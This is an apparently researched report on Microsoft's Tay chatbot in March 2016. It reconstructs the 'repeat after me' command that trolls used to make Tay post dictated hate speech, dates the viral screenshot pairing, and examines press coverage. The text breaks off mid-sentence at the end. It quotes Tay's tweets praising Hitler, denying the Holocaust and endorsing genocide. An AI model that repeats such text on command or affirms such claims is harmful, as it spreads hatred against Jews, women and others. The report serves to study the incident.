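# Microsoft Tay's "humans are super cool" tweet and its Hitler tweets: the March 2016 screenshots and where the words came from

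## 23 March 2016: what Tay was and how its day on Twitter went

Tay was a text chatbot that Microsoft released to the American public on 23 March 2016 and took offline about 16 hours later. It answered anyone who wrote to it on Twitter, and some of its tweets that day praised Hitler and denied the Holocaust. On 24 March a Twitter user named Gerry (@geraldmellor) posted a picture, which this report calls the pairing, that showed a friendly tweet from Tay beside hateful ones. Its caption said Tay had gone from one to the other in under 24 hours. Whether Tay really changed in that way depends on where its words came from, and Microsoft disclosed little about that.

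### A teenage persona with a precedent in China

Microsoft's Technology and Research group built Tay with the company's Bing search team. Fast Company placed the work in Microsoft's Future Social Experience (FUSE) lab, an experimental unit under Lili Cheng. The researcher Kati London led the development. Microsoft aimed Tay at Americans aged 18 to 24, whom it described on Tay's website, in text that Snopes reproduced, as "the dominant users of mobile social chat services in the U.S."

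Tay's persona was a 19-year-old American girl who wrote in slang and emoji. CNNMoney (2016) reported on launch day that her favourite food was "bite sized cookies all day err day yo!" People could talk to Tay on Twitter and on two messaging apps, Kik and GroupMe. Microsoft also opened Snapchat and Facebook accounts, but the bot did not respond to users there, according to Know Your Meme's entry *Tay AI*. London told BuzzFeed News that Tay was "really designed to be entertainment". A Microsoft spokeswoman also told CNNMoney that Tay was meant to entertain, and said the company would use what it learned in future products.

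There was a model for all this in China, where Microsoft had launched a chatbot called Xiaoice in May 2014. In a blog post of 25 March 2016 Peter Lee, the head of Microsoft's research division, wrote that some 40 million people were using Xiaoice, and that Tay was a first attempt to find out whether such a program would be as captivating in a "radically different cultural environment". (Two days earlier Vanian (2016), in *Microsoft Unveils Sarcastic Millennial Chat Bot Powered By Artificial Intelligence*, had given the figure as 15 million. Fortune (2016) later put both numbers into one sentence, with Xiaoice chatting with 15 million out of 40 million, so the smaller seems to be a part of the larger.)

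Xiaoice's engineers later described their system in *The Design and Implementation of XiaoIce, an Empathetic Social Chatbot* (Zhou, Li and colleagues, 2018). They report that they analysed the conversations of millions of people and picked out the users whose chats were free of swearing, bullying and improper requests. Most of these users were young women, so the team gave Xiaoice the persona of an 18-year-old girl. They tuned the whole system to keep people talking. A component called the dialogue manager tracks the conversation and decides at each turn whether to continue open-ended chat or hand over to one of more than 230 "skills", such as recommending a film or telling a story.

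Microsoft never published Tay's architecture, and a paper from late 2018 about a Chinese system is weak evidence for what Microsoft ran on Twitter in March 2016.

### What Microsoft disclosed, and what "smarter" meant

On the website, Microsoft said it had built Tay mainly from anonymised public data that had been "modeled, cleaned, and filtered", as quoted in The Verge's *Twitter taught Microsoft’s AI chatbot to be a racist asshole* (2016). It also used text written by a staff that included improvisational comedians, whom Microsoft declined to name. Tay stored a small profile of each person it talked to. Langley's *We played 'Would You Rather' with Tay, Microsoft's AI chat bot* lists the contents as nickname, gender, favourite food, zip code and relationship status.

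Accounts of Tay's filters differ. Lee wrote that his team had put in "a lot of filtering" and run extensive user studies. In BuzzFeed News' *How The Internet Turned Microsoft's AI Chatbot Into A Neo-Nazi*, sources inside the company spoke of some filters "for vulgarity and the like." Business Insider's *Microsoft deletes racist, genocidal tweets from AI chatbot Tay* (2016) concluded from the tweets that the developers had set no limits on the words Tay could use. These accounts could be true of different parts of the program. For instance, a filter on the training data would not block text that a user asks Tay to repeat.

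The company would not say more than this. When asked how Tay improved with use, London said it was "part of the special sauce". Two other accounts conflict, and no public document shows which is right. The experts in Wired's *It's Your Fault Microsoft's Teen AI Turned Into Such a Jerk* (2016) thought it likely that Microsoft had used neural networks, programs that pick up patterns from large amounts of data, and that the system continually took in new material, including its own conversations. An anonymous commenter on the blog Exploring Possibility Space (2016), who claimed to have worked on an early version, insisted that Tay was a search engine and had nothing to do with AI.

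The best-known statement about Tay, "The more you chat with Tay the smarter she gets", was an advertisement and should be read as one. It could have meant three things. The bot might remember a user's nickname and favourite food; on the website, the sentence goes on to promise a more personalised experience. Engineers might study the logs and improve the product later. Or the software might absorb the language of everyone who wrote to it and reuse it on other people within hours. Many reporters assumed the last meaning, the only one that would let a crowd turn a friendly bot into a hateful one in an afternoon. The Indiana public radio station WBOI (2016), for example, told its audience that Microsoft had designed Tay to watch what others were saying online and repeat it.

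Evidence that Tay learned from users in this way would be a phrase that one user fed to Tay and that Tay later used, unprompted, in a reply to somebody else. Exploring Possibility Space at first stated that users' text had entered Tay's language system and become reusable, but the blog withdrew the statement the same evening, after a search found no evidence of such reuse. flyingpenguin's *Repeat After Me* pointed out that the press, with nearly 100,000 tweets to choose from, had found only a couple of odd replies to offer as examples of bad learning. Know Your Meme says that Tay brought up the trolls' themes with people who had not raised them, but it supports this with one image from the forum 4chan. Neither blog could search every tweet with its context, so they may have missed a real case, but the public record contains no demonstration of the learning that Microsoft's slogan suggested.

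### The kinds of tweet

Most of Tay's tweets seem to have been generated replies, which the software chose or composed in answer to a message without anyone telling it what to say. A partial archive on Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models and data, preserves about 100 tweets from 23 seconds of that evening, which give a fair idea of what Tay's tweets were like. Tay told one person "love is a battle" and another "anyone but chelsea!" About a dozen of the tweets simply express agreement, such as "absolutely yes", "they are" and "im pretty sure it is!"

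The meaning of those assents depends on the questions Tay was answering. In the week before the launch, a BuzzFeed News reporter asked Tay whether it would kill the infant Hitler, and Tay answered "Of course". The evening's archive contains the same two words, addressed to a stranger. A user who put a vile claim to Tay as a yes-or-no question had a decent chance of getting what looked like an endorsement, and a screenshot of the answer could then circulate as Tay's opinion. The archive holds each tweet's text, time and recipients but not the messages around it, so the statement Tay agreed to with "they are" is lost.

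Tay's generated replies were inconsistent. The Verge found that within 15 hours Tay had called feminism a "cult" and a "cancer" and had also posted "i love feminism now".

Other tweets were stock lines that Tay sent to many users in identical or nearly identical form. Eight of the archived tweets invite users to move to private messages, and one, "I lerve tweeting. But I crush chatting. DM me! <3", went to two people six seconds apart. Several others ask for a zip code or a gender, two of the items in Tay's user profiles. The lines are polished, which suggests that the comedians helped write them.

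Users could also send Tay a photo and get a caption. According to BuzzFeed News, the software circled a face and laid a message over the picture. One such joke in the archive reads "Most likely to get kicked out of the nursing home for a wheelchair DUI", and Tay labelled Cheng's own selfie "cougar in the room". Tay also captioned Hitler's face when users submitted it.

Certain words triggered scripts in Tay. The Next Web's *Microsoft just built a chatbot that talks like a teen, emoji included* (2016) listed jokes, stories, games and horoscopes among the things Tay would produce on command. Langley, trying to play "Would you rather?", had to rephrase every question with "prefer" because "rather" made Tay start its own game. The "repeat after me" command, which users could use to make Tay post whatever text they supplied next, seems to have been another such trigger.

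Tay also had fixed answers for some sensitive topics. New America's *The Perfect Tweetstorm* mentions prepared responses about Eric Garner, a black man who died in 2014 after a New York police officer put him in a chokehold. The archive includes the reply "Terrorism of any kind is deplorable," though the question or remark that prompted it is now missing. Reporters most noticed Tay's answer about Gamergate, an online harassment campaign against women in the video-game world that began in 2014. Tay answered questions about it with near-copies of one tweet: "Gamer Gate sux. All genders are equal and should be treated fairly."

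It is unclear who added that answer, or when. The Washington Post's *Trolls turned Tay, Microsoft’s fun millennial AI bot, into a genocidal maniac* (2016) quoted an earlier tweet, "i think i do", as a sign that Tay had at first been won over to Gamergate, and suspected that staff had then intervened. But the archive is full of empty agreement like "i think i do", so the tweet is weak evidence that Tay changed its position. Exploring Possibility Space interpreted the Gamergate answer as a rule built into the software. Either way, a person wrote it, so Tay's most decent statements on Gamergate were no more its own than the text it repeated on command.

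### The day by New York time

News outlets reported the day's events in different time zones. The times below for the first and last tweets come from the tweets' ID numbers, which encode when each was posted and are preserved in links on Know Your Meme. Exploring Possibility Space evidently used Pacific time, because it puts the start of the first discussion of Tay on /pol/, 4chan's "politically incorrect" board, at 11 am, while Know Your Meme puts it at about 2 pm Eastern.

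| New York time | Event |
|---|---|
| 23 March, 8:14 am | Tay posts its first tweet, a drawn-out "hello world" with a globe for the "o" |
| About 2 pm | Users of /pol/ start a discussion of Tay |
| 2:46 pm | Fortune publishes Vanian's launch report, whose samples show nothing worse than a fondness for marijuana |
| About 7:50 pm | A Twitter user comes upon the "repeat after me" command, by the account of Exploring Possibility Space |
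| 9:39 pm | Tay posts the tweets in the Hugging Face archive |
| 24 March, 12:20 am | Tay signs off: "c u soon humans need sleep now so many conversations today thx" |
| 6:50 am | The Verge adds to its story that Microsoft is deleting tweets |

News reports gave different times for Tay's sign-off because they used different time zones. It came at 12:20 am in New York, which The Verge reported as "just past midnight", and 4:20 am in London, which The Guardian reported as 4am. London was four hours ahead of New York instead of the usual five because the United States had already moved its clocks forward for summer and Britain had not. In San Francisco, where Wired is based, it was 9:20 pm, and Wired reported that Tay went offline "by the evening".

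Tay's first and last tweets were 16 hours and 6 minutes apart. The Verge counted more than 96,000 tweets, and New America repeats that figure, while IEEE Spectrum's *In 2016, Microsoft’s Racist Chatbot Revealed the Dangers of Online Conversation* (2019) gives more than 95,000. Tay therefore averaged roughly 100 tweets a minute, and in the archived seconds from the evening it posted more than twice as fast. No staff could have read that many tweets before they went out, and Wired noted that no human made the final decision on what Tay posted.

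After the sign-off, Microsoft posted a notice on the website in Tay's voice: "Phew. Busy day. Going offline for a while to absorb it all." Inverse's *5 Big Questions About Tay, Microsoft's Failed A.I. Twitter Chatbot* (2016) reported that people who sent the Twitter account private messages got instant canned replies about a visit to the engineers.

Microsoft was meanwhile deleting tweets. According to Know Your Meme, the deletions were under way on launch day, while The Verge reported that they began the next morning. The Washington Post wrote that the work took hours, and its reporter saw one offensive tweet disappear on Thursday morning, 24 March, while writing about it. When Business Insider published its story that day, a tweet ranking Hitler above Barack Obama was gone, and an insult to the game developer Zoë Quinn, a frequent target of Gamergate, appeared to be gone too. A Holocaust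 denial and a call for genocide were still up.

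## 24 March 2016: the picture and how it spread

Visibrain's *How Twitter reacted to Microsoft’s racist chatbot disaster* (2016) observed that Twitter users reposted their screenshots while Microsoft deleted tweets. The picture pairing Tay's "humans are super cool" tweet with its Hitler tweets was made of such screenshots. Gerry's caption began "'Tay' went from 'humans are super cool' to full nazi in <24 hrs" and ended with the joke that Gerry was "not at all concerned about the future of AI".

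### Four screenshots

The pairing contained four screenshots, each showing a reply from Tay to one or two named users. *Chatbot Deployment Considerations for Application-Agnostic Human-Machine Dialogues* (Rivas, Chelsi and colleagues, 2020) prints the same four tweets with their recipients and visible timestamps. The tweets are listed here in chronological order, and the timestamps are converted to New York time further below.

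| Tweet | Sent to | Time on the screenshot | New York time |
|---|---|---|---|
| "can i just say that im stoked to meet u? humans are super cool" | @mayank_jee | 23 March, 8:32 pm | 23 March, 8:32 am |
| "chill im a nice person! i just hate everybody" | @UnkindledGurg, @PooWithEyes | 24 March, 8:59 am | 23 March, 8:59 pm |
| "I fucking hate feminists and they should all die and burn in hell" | @NYCitizen07 | 24 March, 11:41 am | 23 March, 11:41 pm |
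| "Hitler was right I hate the jews." | @brightonus33 | 24 March, 11:45 am | 23 March, 11:45 pm |

People who retyped the tweets made small changes. Rivas and colleagues write "you" instead of "u", and their version of the second tweet lacks the exclamation mark that appears in Study Breaks' *The TayTweets Debacle* (2016).

Only the last of the four tweets has anything to do with Nazism, so the caption's "full nazi" is based on a single screenshot. The second tweet is closer to a sulky joke. Study Breaks said it captured "early 21st-century ennui", and it would suit the persona Microsoft had advertised. But it looks like the first step of a decline when it is placed between the greeting and the attack on feminists.

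### When Gerry posted it, and when Tay had tweeted

The gadget blog Ubergizmo linked to the pairing by its tweet number, 712880710328139776, and the number is enough to date it. Twitter built these numbers from the time of posting, counted in milliseconds from a moment in November 2010, and added 22 binary digits to tell apart tweets sent at the same instant. Dividing by 2²² removes the extra digits. Adding 1288834974657 then converts the result to milliseconds since the start of 1970, the usual reference point for computer clocks:

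712880710328139776 ÷ 2²² + 1288834974657 ≈ 1458798980682

That is 05:56:20 on 24 March in Coordinated Universal Time (UTC), or 1:56 am in New York. The formula matches the times recorded elsewhere for two Tay tweets. The archive on Hugging Face lists tweet 712828495009812481 at 02:28:51 UTC, and the formula gives the same second. It gives 12:14:39 UTC for Tay's first tweet, which the Nigerian site TechCabal, in *Microsoft created an AI bot* (2016), put at 1:14 pm, the same minute in Lagos time.

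Gerry posted the pairing an hour and 36 minutes after Tay signed off. The caption's "<24 hrs" was correct, since Tay had been online for 16 hours.

The times on the screenshots cannot be American times, because three of them fall on the morning of 24 March, when Tay was already offline in every American time zone. Twitter displayed times in the viewer's own zone. If one person took all four screenshots, that person's clock had to show 8:32 pm after Tay's first tweet and 11:45 am before its last. The clock must therefore have been between about 7 hours 25 minutes and 8 hours 17 minutes ahead of UTC. The only standard zone in that range is UTC+8, which China, Singapore and Western Australia use. That zone was 12 hours ahead of New York that week, so the clock times in the table match except for "am" and "pm".

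By this reckoning, Tay sent the friendly tweet 18 minutes after its first one. The next tweet in the screenshots came more than 12 hours later, and the last two were four minutes apart, shortly before Tay signed off. Rivas and colleagues write that Tay went from "humans are super cool" to hating everybody "in minutes", but the times in their own table contradict this. All three later tweets came after the reported discovery of the "repeat after me" command at about 7:50 pm.

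The four tweets are in the right order, but Tay's other tweets from that evening do not support the change of temperament they suggest. According to the Hugging Face archive, Tay sent "i love you" or a variant of it at least four times between 10:15 and 10:28 pm. One of these read "i miss you , need & love you". Tay tweeted so much that a person could select tweets to illustrate almost any change of character. For example, pairing "i just hate everybody" with the "i miss you" tweet, sent 76 minutes later, would suggest that Tay had grown kinder.

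### Whether Tay's account posted the tweets

By the time most reporters wrote about Tay, many of the worst tweets survived only in screenshots. Gizmodo's *Here Are the Microsoft Twitter Bot’s Craziest Racist Rants* warned that some of these "might be Photoshopped", though it took Microsoft's admission of trolling as a sign that things really had gone wrong. A Microsoft spokesperson declined that day to confirm that any of the tweets were legitimate, according to Quartz's *Microsoft’s AI millennial chatbot became a racist jerk*.

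Microsoft's apology of 25 March went further. CBS News' *Microsoft shuts down AI chatbot after it turned into a Nazi* (2016) quotes the company as saying it was "deeply sorry for the unintended offensive and hurtful tweets from Tay" and accepting that Tay had "tweeted wildly inappropriate and reprehensible words and images". Microsoft had the records and good reason to expose a forgery, yet it disputed none of the tweets in circulation. But it did not list the tweets it was apologising for, so the apology confirms that Tay posted tweets of this kind, but not that it posted any particular one.

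Reporters at Business Insider and The Washington Post saw offensive tweets on Tay's own page. The Post watched one disappear, an answer about the comedian Ricky Gervais that is not in the pairing. Several outlets quoted the tweet praising Hitler, but their reports are not independent of one another. International Business Times quoted it in an article that included an image credited to Gerald Mellor, evidently the pairing or part of it. The Forward's *Microsoft's A.I. Twitter Robot Praises Hitler, Endorses Trump, Denies Holocaust* relied on International Business Times. Trusted Reviews' *Microsoft sorry for AI Twitter chatbot's neo-Nazi, sex-mad tirades* listed the Hitler and feminists tweets among those since deleted but did not explain how it knew, which makes it weaker evidence.

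Two details in the screenshots are better evidence. First, the times of the four tweets fit within Tay's 16 hours online if the viewer was in a single, real time zone. Someone inventing the tweets could easily have got that wrong. Second, the Hitler tweet includes the name @brightonus33. The Hugging Face archive contains a reply from Tay to that account and one other at 10:17 pm, about an hour and a half before the Hitler tweet, asking "what gender do you identify as?" So the user in the screenshot was in a conversation with Tay that night. The archive also seems reliable, because it contains a joke about "da club" that Quartz embedded on 24 March, with the same words and recipient.

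A forger could still have changed the words in a genuine screenshot but not the name or time. There is no sign that anyone did, and the fact-checking site Snopes treated the offensive tweets in circulation as real. The account very probably posted all four tweets, but a user may have dictated one or more of them.

Tay may have posted the last two tweets while Microsoft was already deleting others. TechCabal linked to a Twitter user's post as an example of the view that Microsoft should have left the offending tweets up. The post's ID number dates it to 10:50 pm New York time on 23 March, nearly an hour before the Hitler tweet. That supports Know Your Meme's date for the first deletions over The Verge's later one.

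### What the newspapers led with

It would be easy to suppose that the pairing made Tay a news story. The most widely shared reports suggest otherwise. Visibrain, which monitors social media, counted 133,160 tweets about the incident between Wednesday morning and Friday afternoon. The links that people shared most were to The Telegraph and Business Insider, followed by Ars Technica, The Verge and The New York Times. (Visibrain did not publish a count for the pairing itself.)

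Several news reports featured tweets other than the ones Gerry had paired, and could have run without his picture. Business Insider's first example was a "highly publicized" tweet that ranked Hitler above Obama and blamed George W. Bush for the attacks of 11 September 2001. The Telegraph highlighted the same tweet and one that began "Repeat after me", according to Nextgov's *Microsoft's Chatbot Became a Racist Jerk After Less Than a Day*, a republication of the Quartz article. The Guardian picked out Tay's answer about Ricky Gervais, which called Hitler "the inventor of atheism". Fortune reported a screenshot from Zoë Quinn, whom Tay had insulted.

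News coverage also conveyed the idea of a fall from innocence without relying on the pairing. The Telegraph's report, preserved in the AI Incident Database's *Incident 6*, a collection of reports on Tay, opened with an "innocent" robot that "transformed" into an evil one. Its headline referred to a "Hitler-loving sex robot". Kotaku contrasted Tay's first tweet, the drawn-out "hello world", with a later one that said Hitler did nothing wrong. Other headlines also described a change. CBS News wrote that Tay "turned into a Nazi", The Washington Post that trolls had turned it into "a genocidal maniac", and TechCabal that the internet had given it "a crash course in racism". Griffin's *Tay Tweets* (2016), in The Independent, described a bot "designed to learn from Twitter" that "ends up endorsing Trump and praising Hitler". Business Insider's headline, however, reported only that Microsoft was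 deleting racist tweets.

The Hitler tweet also circulated without the friendly one. The Forward put it at the top of a list of Tay's "greatest hits", and CBS News quoted it beside a remark about Ted Cruz. The web address of Griffin's article, which seems to preserve an earlier headline, includes "loving Hitler and hating Jews". Pairing the two tweets added a contrasting, quotable line to represent Tay before the trolls arrived.

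### How the contrast passed from one outlet to the next

The Verge was among the first to use the pairing. Its article was online less than five hours after Gerry's tweet, since The Verge added an update to it at 6:50 am New York time. The article embedded the tweet near the top, caption included, and qualified it in the next paragraph. The Verge wrote that the screenshots seemed to show that Tay had absorbed the internet's worst tendencies, but "it's not quite as straightforward as that", because many of the nastiest tweets were words users had told Tay to repeat. It added that some odd remarks had come unprompted and that Tay had no coherent ideology. The account was fair, but only for readers who reached the third or fourth paragraph. The headline and first sentence, in which Twitter had corrupted "an innocent AI chatbot", gave the same version as the caption.

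Ubergizmo credited The Verge as its source and linked to the pairing, but left out the qualification and did not mention the "repeat after me" command. It said Tay went from calling humans "super cool" to praising Hitler and then to abusing feminists, which reverses the order of the last two tweets, and that Tay "picked it all up" from the people who wrote to it.

International Business Times did mention the command. It wrote that Tay "began her day on Twitter like any excitable teenager", quoted the friendly tweet, and introduced the one about feminists with "A few hours later". The two tweets were about 15 hours apart. The Washington Times (2016) took the friendly tweet from International Business Times and also understated the gap, writing that Tay was praising Hitler "soon after" it had begun replying to what others told it.

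The Washington Times also changed the explanation. International Business Times had described two kinds of offensive tweet, those that repeated a user and those that appeared to be Tay's own. The Washington Times turned these into two stages, writing that a bug first made Tay repeat racist comments and "then it began to incorporate the language in its own tweets." A reader would take this to mean that Tay had learned the language, but none of the article's examples shows that.

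*Microsoft's Chatbot Quickly Converted To Bigotry By The Internet* (Luntz, 2016), published on 25 March, contrasts "Humans are super cool" with "Hitler was right", but also explains that trolls had used "repeat after me" to make Tay parrot whatever they liked. The Sociable kept only the first and last of the four tweets, wrote that Tay had "learned and progressed as she was designed to do", and drew a lesson about human prejudice.

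Quartz had opened with the friendly tweet and embedded Gerry's post further down. The article said it was "unclear how much Tay 'learned'" from hateful users, because many of the remarks came from people goading the bot, and some users had ordered it to repeat slurs verbatim. The Root's *How Social Media Turned Microsoft’s Teen Chatbot, ‘Tay,’ Into a Nazi-Loving Racist* borrowed the contrast from Quartz and passed on the point about "repeat after me". But it also said Quartz had noted that many of the sentiments "were actually learned by the bot", when Quartz had said this was unclear.

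## 24 to 27 March 2016: who supplied the words

Reporters agreed that Tay had posted hateful tweets but disagreed about whether it had learned to write them or had copied them on request. A tweet's thread (the chain of messages around it) usually shows which happened. In the days after the shutdown, two bloggers looked for these threads. Davi Ottenheimer wrote the security blog flyingpenguin, and Russell Thomas, a doctoral candidate in computational social science at George Mason University, wrote Exploring Possibility Space.

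### The "repeat after me" command

Using the command took no technical skill. According to Ottenheimer's account on flyingpenguin, a user wrote "repeat after me" and Tay agreed, replying "I will do my best (to copy and paste)". The user then sent the text, and Tay posted the same text.

BuzzFeed News published an example in which a user called @pinchicagoo tried to goad Tay into an anti-Semitic remark in ordinary conversation. Tay declined, saying it was not one to comment on such issues. @pinchicagoo then started the "repeat after me" game and supplied the remark, and Tay posted it. The user and the subject were the same both times, so the command accounted for the change in Tay's response.

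Only the messages before Tay's final tweet show that a user dictated its words. A screenshot of that tweet alone shows Tay's name, the recipient's name and the offensive words, just as it would for a generated reply. On Twitter, a reader could click "View conversation" to see the earlier messages, as in the copy of Tay's page on Know Your Meme, but a screenshot has no working link. A screenshot of only the last two messages, in which a user writes something vile and Tay writes it back, can also mislead, because without the earlier "repeat after me" it looks like a bot picking up bad language.

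Ottenheimer compared the trick to playing back a recording of your own voice and announcing that the tape recorder is alive. He thought trolls cropped their screenshots to deceive people. Some may have, but others might have captured only the tweet because it amused them.

### How far /pol/ organised the trolling

Thomas's timeline on Exploring Possibility Space has three entries for 23 March. At 11:00 somebody started a thread on /pol/ called "Tay - New AI from Microsoft". At about 16:50 a Twitter user, @MacreadyKurt, discovered the command by accident. At 16:55 a user called @BASED_AN0N posted instructions on /pol/, with an example showing that they worked.

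Thomas gave no time zone for these entries, but they appear to be in Pacific time. If so, the instructions went up at 7:55 pm New York time, and readers of /pol/ could talk to Tay for nearly six hours before they had the command and for less than four and a half hours afterwards.

Thomas found that the board's users at first trolled Tay enthusiastically but more or less at random, showing no knowledge of how it worked. According to Know Your Meme, the thread received 315 replies and more than 15 screenshots from Twitter, Kik and GroupMe. Many of the users' messages to Tay repeated the board's slogans, including "Hitler did nothing wrong".

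The best public evidence of coordination is that the instructions came five minutes after the discovery. People on /pol/ were watching Tay together and passing on what worked. But Thomas did not find a plan or a division of labour, and by his account @MacreadyKurt found the command by accident. There is also no count of the dictated tweets that came from /pol/ readers. BuzzFeed News reported that word also spread on 8chan, a similar forum, and that @pinchicagoo got involved as people noticed what others were making Tay say.

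Wikipedia editors later disagreed about 4chan's part in *Talk:Tay (chatbot)* (2016). One, who claimed to have joined in, wrote in 2017 that a growing number of 4chan users had agreed to wreck the bot. Another had removed the article's mention of 4chan, partly for lack of sources and partly because too few people seemed to have taken part to affect Tay. The second reason would hold only if Tay had to absorb a lot of abuse before posting any, but one person could make it post abuse with the command.

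### Microsoft's changing explanation

Microsoft claimed more coordination than this, and its explanation changed over two days. In its first statement, which The Verge added to its story at 10:52 am New York time on 24 March, Microsoft said of Tay, "As it learns, some of its responses are inappropriate". The company said these responses reflected how some people were talking to Tay, and did not mention an attack.

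A second statement blamed "a coordinated effort by some users to abuse Tay's commenting skills". TechRadar printed it in *Microsoft's chat bot is yanked offline after Twitter users warp it*. AFP received it on Thursday, 24 March, and quoted it in *Microsoft grounds foul-mouthed teen-speak bot* (2016).

Microsoft then began calling the "effort" an "attack". The Washington Post quoted the company as saying that "a coordinated attack by a subset of people exploited a vulnerability in Tay". In Microsoft's apology of 25 March, *Learning from Tay's introduction* (2016), Peter Lee wrote that his team had prepared for many kinds of abuse but had made "a critical oversight for this specific attack".

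Lee did not say what the vulnerability was, as both the Post and the BBC's *Tay* pointed out. The obvious candidate is the "repeat after me" command, a specific weakness that people had exploited that evening. But two details suggest that Microsoft may have had more in mind. Lee apologised for images as well as words, and the known examples of the command produced text. "Commenting skills" could also refer to Tay's photo captions, since in a tweet preserved on Know Your Meme, Tay boasts about "commenting on pics" and asks for a picture.

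Microsoft had the logs, so it could have seen coordination that outsiders could not. But it also had an interest in blaming attackers, and it published nothing from the logs to support its claim that the attack was "coordinated".

### The best-known tweets, one by one

Threads or reported prompts survive for several of the famous tweets. Know Your Meme shows a user called @ExcaliburLost asking "Did the Holocaust happen?" and Tay answering "it was made up". JTA's *Microsoft pulls tweeting robot after it expresses admiration for Hitler* (2016) adds that an emoji of clapping hands followed. Tay's reply does not copy the user's question, so nobody dictated the answer.

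The same goes for the reply about Ricky Gervais. Tay was answering a user who asked whether Gervais was an atheist, and Thomas found a copy of the thread in Google's cache.

International Business Times' *Microsoft Apologizes For Chatbot Tay’s Holocaust Denying, Racist And Anti-Feminism Tweets* describes two more exchanges. When a user asked whether Tay supported genocide, it replied "I do indeed", another case of Tay readily agreeing. Tay also called feminism "cancer" in reply to a user who had posted the same message. It may have copied the message without being told to, or it may have been following an earlier "repeat after me" instruction.

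For other tweets, there is only the text or a reporter's summary of it. For example, Kotaku's *Microsoft Releases AI Twitter Bot That Immediately Learns How To Be Racist* reports that Tay declared that Hitler did nothing wrong, but does not say what prompted the tweet. In the table, "unknown" means that the public evidence does not establish who supplied the words.

| Tweet | Thread seen? | Origin |
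|---|---|---|
| "humans are super cool" (in the pairing) | No | Unknown |
| "i just hate everybody" (in the pairing) | No | Unknown |
| The tweet wishing death on feminists (in the pairing) | No | Unknown |
| "Hitler was right I hate the jews." (in the pairing) | No | Unknown |
| "Hitler did nothing wrong" | No | Unknown |
| "bush did 9/11", with praise for Hitler and an insult to Obama | No | Unknown |
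| A call for genocide, shown by Business Insider | No | Apparently dictated, in Business Insider's judgement |
| The anti-Semitic remark supplied by @pinchicagoo | Yes | Dictated |
| "it was made up", about the Holocaust | Yes | Generated reply |
| Ricky Gervais and "the inventor of atheism" | Yes | Generated reply |
| "I do indeed", about supporting genocide | Prompt reported | Generated reply |
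| Feminism as "cancer", to a user who had said so | Prompt reported | Unknown: an echo or dictated |
| "swagger since before internet was even a thing", on a photo of Hitler | Yes | Photo caption |

The source of the wording is unknown for all four tweets in the pairing. The Washington Times, for instance, quoted the Hitler tweet without showing what the user had written first. The three hostile tweets came after the reported discovery of the command, so users could have dictated them, but Tay was still generating replies of its own at that hour. Tay had also sent the recipient of the Hitler tweet an ordinary question earlier in the evening, which fits either explanation.

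The friendly tweet came more than 11 hours before the reported discovery of the command, so dictation is unlikely, though somebody could have used it earlier without telling anyone. It is also unknown whether "humans are super cool" was a stock line or a reply composed for that one user.

Capital letters in a tweet do not show that a user supplied the words. The last two tweets in the pairing capitalise "I" and "Hitler", whereas the first two have "im" and a small "i". This difference could come from users, because a dictated tweet would keep the user's own typing. But lines that Microsoft's staff seem to have written for Tay, such as its answer on Gamergate, also have capitals.

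"Hitler did nothing wrong" was a slogan on /pol/ before Tay existed, and people were sending it to the bot that afternoon. The phrase almost certainly reached Tay from outside, possibly through the "repeat after me" command, from a message Tay was echoing, or from the text Microsoft had used to build the bot.

### Did Tay also learn from the trolls?

Estimates of how much users dictated ranged from "some" to nearly all, and none of the sources published a count. Business Insider wrote that dictation had happened in "some — but not all" cases. The Verge said it explained "many" of the nastiest tweets, and The Guardian, as quoted on Exploring Possibility Space, said "most". Ottenheimer wrote that it was "almost always" the cause.

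Ottenheimer bases his claim on tens of thousands of tweets that he says he analysed. He published what he called "a small non-random sample" of them, which cannot show how common dictation was. The Holocaust and Gervais replies disprove his further claim that any objectionable statement began with somebody saying "repeat after me", as do some of Tay's remarks about Caitlyn Jenner, a transgender celebrity. The Verge found that users who tweeted just "Bruce Jenner", her former name, got both praise and a transphobic jibe.

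Ottenheimer's estimate of "almost always" could still be right, because a few generated replies would make little difference among thousands of dictated tweets. But it would not show where any particular tweet came from. His advice that readers ask for the thread whenever someone cites an objectionable tweet is more useful.

At 5:25 pm Pacific, Thomas publicly withdrew his claim that Tay could reuse dictated text in later conversations, and wrote that it "ONLY repeated the text" after the prompt. By 6:45 he had read Business Insider's statement that "some — but not all" of the tweets were dictated. He doubted the "not all" because the pictures in the article seemed to come from trolls' posts, not Twitter threads. Fifteen minutes later he added the Gervais thread and accepted that nobody had dictated Tay's words in it.

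He did not think it showed learning from trolls, either. He thought it looked like software had assembled the sentence from a large body of text, linking Hitler, totalitarianism and atheism and attaching them to the wrong man. He suggested that if Tay had been asked whether Gervais was a Christian, it might have said that Gervais learned religion from Jesus, "the inventor of Christianity". This is a guess about the mechanism, but it raises a possibility that many of the news reports left out, which is that an offensive tweet nobody dictated might come from the material Microsoft started with rather than from anything users had said that day.

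BuzzFeed News took the opposite view. It wrote that Tay had absorbed the abuse as part of its learning process and begun to "regurgitate" it unprompted, and it described the command as a way of teaching Tay hate speech. But its examples were the @pinchicagoo exchange, others that followed the same pattern, and photo captions. Tay repeated @pinchicagoo's remark right after receiving it, which is evidence of copying but doesn't show whether the remark stayed in the system.

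Kristian Hammond, a computer scientist at Northwestern University, took a position between these two in MIT Technology Review's *How to Fix Microsoft’s Offensive Chatbot Using Tips from Marvin Minsky*. He thought Tay reused people's text by recording, slicing and reassembling strings of words, but he objected to calling this "learning" because Tay did not understand what it was saying. He gave no example of a reused phrase. He hoped Tay would return and explain the source of every tweet, which would have settled the argument.

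The sort of absorption BuzzFeed News described is possible. Thomas quoted a programmer whose own chatbot became "casually racist" a day or two after going live. The programmer searched the bot's logs, which in Tay's case only Microsoft had, and found the one vitriolic user responsible. He or she then watched the racism fade over the following months as the bot picked up other words.

A later case study, Ethics Unwrapped's *A.I. & Trust* (2025), comes closer to providing an example. A troll told Tay that Jews "prolly did 9/11", and Tay soon tweeted the claim without the "prolly". The wording changed, so Tay did not repeat that message exactly. But the case study does not specify whom Tay was addressing. If Tay was replying to the same troll, it may only have been rephrasing the troll's message, as chatbots often do.

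### Where the command came from

Thomas thought a programmer had written the command as a fixed rule, because it was an order and the rest of Tay was built for chat. He guessed that the developers had used it for early testing and forgotten to remove it. On 26 March he announced what he believed was its source in Exploring Possibility Space's *Microsoft #TAYFAIL Smoking Gun* (2016).

The lead came from a reader who remembered similar behaviour in chatroom bots of the late 1990s. Those bots ran on AIML, the Artificial Intelligence Markup Language, a format for writing a chatbot's rules by hand. Each rule pairs a pattern, the wording the program looks for in a user's message, with a template, the answer it gives when it finds that wording. A pattern can include a blank that matches anything, and the template can insert whatever the user put there. With a rule for "repeat this" followed by a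 blank, the program can return the user's words without learning or understanding them.

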